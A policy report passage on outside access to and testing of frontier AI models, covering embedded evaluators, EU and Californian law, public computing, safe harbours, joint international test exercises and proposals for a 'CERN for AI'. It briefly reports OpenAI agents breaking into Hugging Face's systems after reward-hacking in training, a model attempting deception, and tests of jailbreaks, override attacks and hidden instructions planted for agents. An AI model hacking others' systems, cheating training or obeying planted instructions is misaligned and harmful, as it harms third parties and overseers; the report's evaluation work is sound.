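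On 29 September six companies signed a further set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls, and says that the United States is sticking to self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

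Some companies have started to let evaluators work inside them. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and the use of its internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One agreement, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), lets six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine training, testing and internal use for signs that models try to subvert human control. OpenAI limits what they can see, but they may explain those limits in public.

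Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Such a gap was possible because both the promise and the agreements were voluntary. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight, which is a fair question while the company chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement.

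### What the law requires

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to bring them into line. Developers must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can demand, and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

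The code of practice details how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk, and most of them must have outside evaluators test the model. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused when the code came out, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act.

Most of this information goes to the regulator and stays there. The AI Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and its scientific panel can ask the Commission to request documents from a developer. Other researchers have no legal right to either kind of access. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain internal data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks to society. A similar right for AI would be a natural next step, though a leak of model weights could do much more harm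 than a leak of social media data.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally. Few other laws cover models that the public cannot use. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because staff often know things that formal reports leave out.

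Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes losing control of a model when this causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour. Anthropic probably had no duty to report the July incident at AISI, because nobody was hurt and the model was trying to deceive a stranger. The EU code is broader, since signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if nobody is injured.

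A narrow definition of a reportable incident saves officials from reading thousands of trivial reports, but it excludes near misses, which are often the most useful evidence. Airlines report near misses for this reason. California's office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so researchers will learn roughly how many incidents occurred but little about their causes.

Illinois has gone further on audits. From January 2028, the state's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to pay for independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, as MINT Research reports.

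| Route | Status in December 2026 | What companies provide | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Models to test before release | Whatever the institutes publish |
| US framework | Voluntary on paper | Models for cyber tests, up to 30 days before release | Very little |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Documents, evaluations and incident reports to the AI Office | A summary of training data |
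| California's SB 53 | In force, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk to a state office | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and incident totals from 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Independent audits | Audit summaries |

Legal requirements are better for information that every company should report in the same form, such as incidents, but voluntary agreements have so far given outsiders deeper access. Anthropic voluntarily let METR's staff use its internal tools, and a law requiring such access would have to define in advance which tools and records it covered. Governments probably need both, with a legal minimum that companies cannot withdraw if relations worsen.

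### Whether access produces evidence

Companies' promises of access prompted the think tank Brookings to ask how to make sure evaluation results are useful (*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). Others working on evaluation have suggested several answers.

AI evaluations also need better experimental design. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that readers of an AI evaluation should ask what it measured and which claims that supports, as they would with a biology paper. For example, a test of whether a model can answer exam questions about viruses does not measure whether a novice could grow one. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

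The evaluators also have to be free to report what they find. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to control their own reports, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls on companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Cotra adds that publishing the evidence makes it easier to spot evaluators who are lenient with the company.

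Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

METR's difficulty in interpreting what it saw at Anthropic supports the Brookings title.

Researchers cannot do good experiments on something they cannot access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR investigated the incident and spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but according to MINT Research, METR and OpenAI had agreed to exclude how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI investigated that question itself and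 reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that later training had reinforced the behaviour. So only OpenAI has examined what is probably the most important part of the incident, although METR's investigators had the skill and independence to examine it too if they had been given access.

The two arguments are therefore compatible, and which matters more depends on the case. The problem at Anthropic was a lack of methods for interpreting what METR saw, while at OpenAI it was a lack of access to the training run. A government negotiating access should start with the question it wants answered, list the records needed to answer it, and get a written right to publish. Otherwise it may treat being allowed to work in the company's office as a success in itself.

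### Public computing

Researchers who download an open-weight model get the first four levels of access without asking anyone. They still need computing power to run it, so several governments have built or planned public computers for research.

The UK's largest supercomputer is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It cost £225 million, opened fully in 2025 and has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Researchers in universities and companies apply for time on it, and AISI has priority access to the national programme that includes Isambard-AI.

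A rough calculation shows how far Isambard-AI falls short of a frontier developer's computers. Each chip can do about 990 trillion calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run project might achieve 40% of that, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ a second across the whole machine. Training a model just large enough to fall under SB 53 takes 10²⁶ calculations, which would occupy Isambard-AI for about 18 months if nobody else used it. In 2025 xAI's Colossus data centre had about 200,000 chips, many of the same generation. At the same efficiency, it could train that model in about two weeks, and frontier developers have built much larger sites since.

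The EU's JUPITER supercomputer, in Germany, is bigger than Isambard-AI. It has about 24,000 chips of the same type and would take about four months. Climate scientists, physicists and others also compete for time on it. The EU is adding "AI factories", which offer computing power and advice to researchers and start-ups, and plans "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each.

The US National AI Research Resource shares out time on many computers. The task force that designed it asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but it began in January 2024 as a much smaller pilot run by the National Science Foundation. American researchers and teachers apply with a short proposal. Companies, including some frontier developers, donate part of the computing, which raises the same worry about dependence as the model credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

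California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California, and report by January 2027. The planning itself depends on money from the state budget.

These machines are too small to reproduce frontier training, but much safety research does not require it. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model). The study of alignment midtraining used 190 million tokens about a charter. Repeating that step on an open model with 70 billion parameters would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ calculations, or less than a minute of Isambard-AI's full capacity. A university could repeat it hundreds of times with different documents.

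Other questions depend on scale. To find out whether a training method makes models more deceptive as they grow, researchers would have to train several models of increasing size, with and without the method, and repeat some runs to rule out chance. Public machines can do this for small models but not for those near the frontier, where the answer matters most. Governments could build computers twenty times as large, but each would cost billions and become outdated quickly. Paying for a few large experiments on the companies' own computers would probably be cheaper, and outsiders could design the experiments and publish the results.

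### Testing without permission

Researchers do much independent testing through ordinary accounts, without an agreement with the company. Those who try to make a model misbehave often break the company's terms of service, and the company can close their accounts. Some also worry about lawsuits or prosecution under anti-hacking laws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, which examined the policies of seven major AI companies, says that many companies also block requests in ways that keep researchers from finding safety problems.

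The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who follow certain rules. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records that several people had called for one. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing researchers who act in good faith. A technical one would also stop companies from closing these researchers' accounts, or at least give them an independent appeal.

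Supporters point to computer security, where companies used to threaten people who reported flaws and now often pay them. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy covers research on security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for bias or for bad advice on suicide. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for AI research of this kind, partly because researchers' main difficulty was the companies' control of their own platforms. Supporters also argue that companies should not be able to choose their critics, which they can do when every serious test needs their approval.

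The main argument against a safe harbour is that a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. A company that sees someone trying to get instructions for making a nerve agent cannot wait months to see whether they publish a paper before it closes the account. Published methods for getting round safeguards also help criminals until the company fixes the safeguards. NTIA adds that outside access can put trade secrets and people's private data at risk.

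Conditions can meet most of these objections. Researchers could first register their project with a university or an independent body, give the company time to fix any problems they find, and avoid other people's data. A general safe harbour seems unwise for the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, and governments should limit that testing to vetted teams. For research on bias, deception or harmful advice, the case for protection is much stronger than the case against it.

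Signatories to the EU's code of practice already promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against the independent evaluators they give access to after a model's release, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as responsible disclosure. That helps researchers whom a company has accepted, but someone who tests the same model through an ordinary account without telling the company still has to rely on its tolerance.

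## How national institutes test together and share results

A government that hears of another country's test result has to decide whether to rely on it. Few governments have the staff to repeat the test, and companies are unlikely to give every country early access to their models. Since 2024, nine countries and the European Union have been trying to agree on how to test, so that they can use each other's findings. Their group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

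### From Seoul to Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which set out an ambition to develop "an international network among key partners". The signatories listed steps they might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and writing tests. The list opens with "may include", and they would share information only "as appropriate", so the statement does not oblige them to share any.

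The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, and the same ten were members in July 2026. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul Statement. Germany and Italy signed it but take part only through the EU.

The Network does not seem to have any money of its own. According to NIST's fact sheet on the Network's launch (2024), six governments and foundations separately promised a total of "more than $11 million" for research on AI-generated content for the first meeting. The total appears to count only the first of four annual payments from South Korea. The American share of $3.8 million was to come through the aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025, so some of it may never have reached researchers. Without a common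 budget, joint work depends on which institutes volunteer their staff, and Singapore has done much of it.

The Network adopted its new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

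The members' aim has also narrowed. In 2024 they had four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret results, and global inclusion and information sharing. They now concentrate on measuring what AI can do, mainly on the grounds that reliable measurement builds trust and helps people adopt AI. In February 2026 NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced their first list of agreed practices. The narrower aim is easier to agree on and may have helped keep the United States involved. But governments at Bletchley wanted to understand risks, and measuring a model's abilities precisely is only part of that.

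### How a joint test works

The members first choose a model, usually an open-weight one that each institute can run without asking the developer. They pick tasks, often from public benchmarks, and translate them if the test covers several languages. Next they agree on how to score the answers and on settings such as the wording of the prompt, the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Then one or more institutes run the test, and the members compare results. If the scores differ, they exchange code and full records of the answers to find out why.

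In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used old, easy benchmarks because they wanted to study the testing process rather than the model. One consisted of school mathematics problems. Another tested reading comprehension and included questions that the text could not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores:

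| Institute | Mathematics (%) | Reading (F1 score, out of 100) | Set-up for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

In mathematics, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code, read the answers together, and traced the difference to the limit on how long the model could reason and to the software that picked out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was almost the same as the American one.

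In the reading test, the institutes varied the prompts on purpose. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, although the stated margins of error were less than half a point. Those margins evidently did not cover the choice of set-up, which affected the scores far more. If a law had applied to models scoring above 80, it would have covered Llama on the American figure but not on the other two. The institutes suggested reporting a range of scores across several reasonable set-ups, which would show a minister how much the result depends on the tester's choices.

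The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have exaggerated the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore and Japan led this part, and the members translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks into nine languages. Singapore then ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and people checked its grades.

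*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the two models gave acceptable answers 85% of the time on average and the other 74%. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but some of the gaps were large. The Japanese team found that attempts to override one model's instructions worked 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English.

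The automated grader made serious mistakes. On 400 Japanese prompts, human reviewers judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, but the grader flagged only 41 of them. A government relying on the grader would have put the failure rate at about 10% instead of 20%. A common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The true gap may be larger, because the reviewers could see the grader's verdicts and may have tended to agree with them. The grader was sometimes too strict in Swahili, so testers cannot correct its results by doubling the failure rate it reports.

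Translation caused problems that only people who knew the language and the country would notice. In one Malay prompt, a request to "forge" handwriting became a much more innocent request to "copy" it. A prompt about infringing the copyright in a T. S. Eliot poem did not work for the Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

The UK ran a cybersecurity part of the exercise, and the members agreed on all its prompts in advance. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling their results, as they had in the first exercise.

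### Testing agents

In its third exercise, published in July 2025, the Network tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which the members ran in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to someone else.

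One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. These figures are hard to interpret, because an agent could fail a harmless task by doing damage, by refusing to help or by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. The Canadian team found that both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but suspected that this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. If so, the models will become less safe in Farsi as they get better at following instructions in it.

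The samples were also small. One model passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. Treating the two sets of 156 tasks as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to 21 percentage points. The two automated graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

In a separate cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect overall. But raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier set of tasks by 39%, while the other model's scores hardly changed. (The closing list of findings in Seah and colleagues' paper attributes the drop to the other model, which contradicts their detailed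 results.) Giving every model the same temperature is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

Doubling each agent's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not be true of more capable models. AISI later found that computing limits do change cyber scores, which suggests they were right.

Some of the tasks were faulty. The instructions for one named a file that did not exist, which spoiled four of one agent's ten attempts. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but faults like these make a model look less capable than it is, which can give false reassurance when the test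 is for dangerous abilities.

These exercises have done more to improve testing than to show which models are dangerous. They appear to have used only models that were already public. The British and American institutes worked as a pair to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, running "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The full reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States as a participant, although it helped to analyse the second exercise, and the third used an American version of one benchmark.

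### The first best-practice document

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring, and it builds on draft guidance from NIST.

The Network advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing and what they want to measure. They should then check that the benchmark measures it, that it is hard enough to distinguish between good models, and that the answers were not in the models' training data. While running the test, evaluators should record every setting, keep the full logs and run each question several times. They should also look for cheating and for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested. Much of this advice would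 have prevented problems in the joint exercises, including the advice to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample and to begin with small trial runs to catch faults.

The most specific advice is about adjusting prompts to get the best performance from a model. Evaluators who adjust prompts on the same questions they use for the final score can end up with a set-up that works only on those questions. The Network therefore suggests adjusting prompts on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the rest unseen until the end. With a small benchmark, this leaves too few questions for a precise result. An evaluator with 200 questions might keep 50 for the final test, and a score of 80% on those would have a margin of error of about 11 points. The Network acknowledges that the number of questions usually matters more than the percentages.

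The guidance is sound, but it leaves out much of what governments most need. It does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, models' tendencies, experiments on whether a model helps people do something dangerous, or how to interpret results. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention in the next round.

In February, the members listed five open questions in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and three institutes have since published papers on three of them. Singapore's paper discusses how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and users, rather than just the model. France's advises evaluators with little money to start with quick tests, and to ask which decision a test is for and what result would change that decision. Canada's is about what to publish. The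 other two questions are whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, and how far evaluators should be free to depart from a standard report template.

### What institutes can share

Methods and software are the easiest things to share. Singapore's Moonshot and AISI's Inspect are free testing software, and the Network has used both. Using the same software makes results easier to compare, but evaluators still have to agree on the settings.

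The Network published the datasets from its second exercise, so anyone can repeat the work. But a developer's next model may learn the published answers in training, so the Network advises evaluators to consider keeping questions or answers private.

Publishing results can cause trouble with companies. Vij and colleagues name the two models they tested but do not say which model got which scores, and Seah and colleagues do not name their models at all. Withholding these details is reasonable in a study of testing methods, and it probably makes cooperation easier. But a Japanese regulator who reads that 64% of attacks succeeded against one model cannot tell which company to contact.

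Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, with "selective disclosure" to withhold dangerous details such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons and methods for getting round safeguards. An institute could announce that a model helped novices with a laboratory procedure, and explain how it ran the experiment, without publishing the prompts that worked. Other governments would have to take part of the result on trust unless the institute showed them the prompts in private.

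Commercial secrecy also limits what institutes can share. An institute that tests an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement cannot freely pass on what it learns about the model's design, and the developer could end the agreement if it suspected the institute of doing so.

Governments also keep secrets from each other. When the Network first met, the United States also announced its own task force to test models for national security risks. The task force was partly meant to maintain American leadership in AI, which is a reason not to share everything. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, even though AISI belonged to the Network. The Network has no published rule against one member doing this to another.

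### How inclusive the Network is

At Bletchley, governments promised to support an "internationally inclusive" research network. Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Declaration, nine are individual members and five more take part through the EU. The other 14, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, do not take part. Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income country.

The founding documents do not explain why the group is so small, but there are good reasons. Members need to have an institute, and the Atlantic Council noted at the time that only a few signatories of the Seoul Statement had one. A small group can also work quickly. The three institutes in the first exercise met weekly to discuss technical matters and went through each other's code, which would be hard with 28. Finally, governments will share sensitive findings only with countries they trust, and the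 United States would probably not share tests for weapons risks with China.

These reasons do not explain all the absences. India has had its own institute since 2025 but is still not a member. In the joint exercises, Singapore handled Hindi and Canada handled Telugu. Their native speakers did careful work, but the copyright problem in the Cantonese test shows that reviewers also need to know the laws and customs of the place where people will use the model. Kenya's contribution suggests that a country can help without a large institute. Its team wrote ten new fraud tasks and reviewed the Swahili answers.

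China's absence also matters, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and the Network has no Chinese member to ask about them. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If two groups of countries test models in different ways, their results could differ as much as the British and American reading scores did, with nobody comparing the code.

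The United Nations now has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) points to growing participation in the AI summits. These meetings include many more countries than the Network, but governments use them to talk rather than to test models. The Network could open some of its technical work to any country willing to contribute. The multilingual exercise doesn't seem to have needed secrecy, since the Network published the questions afterwards. Members could still keep work on weapons and unreleased models within a smaller group.

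### The US-China dialogue

Separately, the United States and China are discussing AI with each other. They held official talks in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. After they met again in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

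Before that summit, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. Such a channel requires much less of the two governments than joint testing does, because they do not need to exchange models or agree on how to score them. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might take this for an attack by the US government, and a quick message could prevent a dangerous mistake. They would still have to believe the message, which is one reason to start exchanging information before a crisis.

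The wider dialogue will be harder. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists issues the two sides have to address, including who takes part, open-source models, Chinese access to American models and US controls on chip exports. It suggests following the example of the two governments' earlier statements that humans should control nuclear weapons. Each government adopted that policy for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and how to announce it. This approach could work for simple commitments that each side already wants to make, but it would give neither side evidence about the other's models.

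The two countries may also soon make that evidence harder to get. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models. If China stopped releasing new open models abroad, AISI could no longer test them as freely as it does now.

An incident channel also depends on governments learning of incidents in time. Even California's usual 15-day deadline for developers' reports could be too slow. In the power company example, Chinese officials might discover the break-in and decide how to respond before anyone in Washington had heard of it.

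## Proposals for a joint international laboratory

The Network has no common budget, so its joint work is limited to what member institutes volunteer to do. Some people want governments to pool money, staff and computing power in one institution instead. They often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have run together since 1954.

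People use "joint international laboratory" to mean very different things. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), it could mean a computing service for any large AI project, a centre that applies AI to goals such as clean energy, or a "CERN for AI Safety" that studies how AI systems behave and how to control them. Another question is whether the laboratory would build frontier models itself.

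### Three versions of the idea

A safety laboratory would study models that other organisations build. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, the AI Safety Project, which would have a lot of computing power, its own engineers and agreements with leading developers for access to their models. Its researchers would work on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse.

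A laboratory could also build frontier models. Its researchers could then study every stage of training without asking a company's permission, but the laboratory would have to spend roughly as much as the companies do and would become another competitor at the frontier. Ho and colleagues assign this work to a separate institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or acquire advanced models and give its members access to them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes furthest, proposing an international body that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI.

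A distributed network would leave researchers where they are and connect them through shared computers, data and grants. When the EU's science advisers backed a "CERN for AI", one of them, Nicole Grobert, said a physical institute in a single place would be outdated now that so many people work from home. Science|Business also quoted Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, as saying that expanding existing facilities would be cheaper than starting from scratch. A network is easier for small countries to join, but it is poorly suited to work that needs secrecy or a team in one room.

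### The main plans

The best-known British plan is Sentinel, which Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A New National Purpose*, a joint report by former prime minister Tony Blair and former foreign secretary William Hague. The UK would set up a national laboratory to test, understand and control advanced AI without waiting for other countries to agree, and they could join later. Within five years, Sentinel was to become the "brain" of an international regulator. Macon-Cooney and colleagues cited DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a guide to the cost, and said funding nothing would be better than funding a laboratory too small to matter globally. Times Higher Education reported that they also wanted to wind down the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and fund Sentinel instead.

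In September 2024 the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put a much more expensive plan to the EU. *CERN for AI* asked for €30–35 billion over three years to pay for competitive computing power. The think tank's follow-up blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), describes a laboratory that would research trustworthy AI and build advanced models. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, while in-house teams would do the work that needs security or close collaboration. The member countries would keep ultimate control through a board, and two independent expert boards would advise them.

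Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to make Europe richer and more secure, and to make AI more trustworthy. These aims could conflict if safety tests gave reason to delay a European model, because the governments deciding whether to wait would have paid billions to catch up with the United States.

Academic designs tend to include less detail about funding. Stanford HAI (2022) proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute for AI research in general, not specifically for safety. It would be based at an American university, with its own laboratory and possibly satellite centres. According to PYMNTS, Duncan Cass-Beggs and two colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, have designed a joint laboratory in response to the risks of highly advanced AI.

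The table compares three of the plans with RAISE, the programme that the EU adopted.

| Plan | Purpose | Cost | Control | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, 2023 | Safety research and testing | DeepMind's £1bn a year as a guide | A technical expert with freedoms like ARIA's | UK, open to foreign partners |
| AI Safety Project, 2023 | Safety research | No estimate | Probably led at first by the US and UK governments, AI companies and civil society | Not specified |
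| CERN for AI, 2024–25 | Research on trustworthy AI, and building advanced models | €30–35bn over three years | EU and EEA countries, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Europe |
| RAISE, launched 2025 | Helping scientists use AI | €107m in first grant calls | European Commission | No single site |

### What governments have adopted

No government has yet set up a joint international laboratory for AI safety. The UK came closest to adopting Sentinel when it founded AISI. But ministers had announced £100 million for AISI's forerunner, an AI taskforce, before the Sentinel report came out, so the report cannot be the only reason AISI exists. AISI is smaller and weaker than Sentinel was meant to be. Its funding of £60 million a year is 6% of the DeepMind figure, and it is not part of any regulator. It has still become one of the most influential bodies of its kind, which suggests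 that Macon-Cooney and colleagues were too pessimistic about what a small laboratory could do, at least in testing.

The EU has adopted the CERN label more readily than the plan behind it. In July 2024 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does (The Next Web, *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’*, 2024). The Commission followed this in November 2025 by launching the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). According to Science|Business (2025), RAISE connects existing centres and creates no new physical institute. It helps scientists apply AI in fields such as materials science, but does little for research on AI's dangers. Its budget of €107 million is about a third of 1% of what the think tank had asked for. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor who attended three sessions on RAISE at its launch, said he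 still did not know concretely what it was.

The EU is spending far more on hardware. Von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU money for a partnership called InvestAI, according to *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025). AIwire (2025) reports that the Commission says CERN's ambition inspired its planned "gigafactories". However, these are computing centres, and nothing about them requires their users to do safety research.

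The EU has also taken a small step towards building frontier models. In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition, announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026), to fund one project to train such a model. The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, and the winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's joint supercomputers for a year, according to *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from the Portuguese science funder FCT. If the supercomputers' combined capacity were twice that of JUPITER, the largest of them, the full 2.5% would equal about 1,200 of JUPITER's chips. At 40% efficiency, those chips could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ calculations in a year. That is just over the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, but less than a sixth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

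In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and check compliance rather than do research. The signatories included Germany, Canada and Singapore, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign.

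### How far the comparison with CERN holds

Particle physicists needed a machine too expensive for most countries to build alone. Even the United States cancelled its own giant collider in 1993, after spending about $2 billion, and later helped pay for CERN's. An unfinished collider produces no results, so governments had to pool their money or go without. No company was racing to discover the same particles. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, so members had little to hide from each other.

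Some AI safety research has similar economics. Training a series of large models to find out whether a method makes them deceptive costs more than a university can pay, and every country could use the answer. If ten countries pooled their funding and each matched AISI's £60 million a year, they would have £1.8 billion over three years. That is about 6% or 7% of the think tank's proposed budget for a laboratory that also builds models, but it would pay for many safety experiments.

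The differences between CERN and a joint AI laboratory are larger, though. Computing power can be divided among many sites or rented for a few weeks, so governments can run an experiment together without building a shared facility. CERN's main collider started up in 2008, and physicists plan to use an upgraded version into the 2040s, whereas AI chips are out of date within a few years. A joint laboratory would therefore need governments to keep providing large sums, and they might change their minds.

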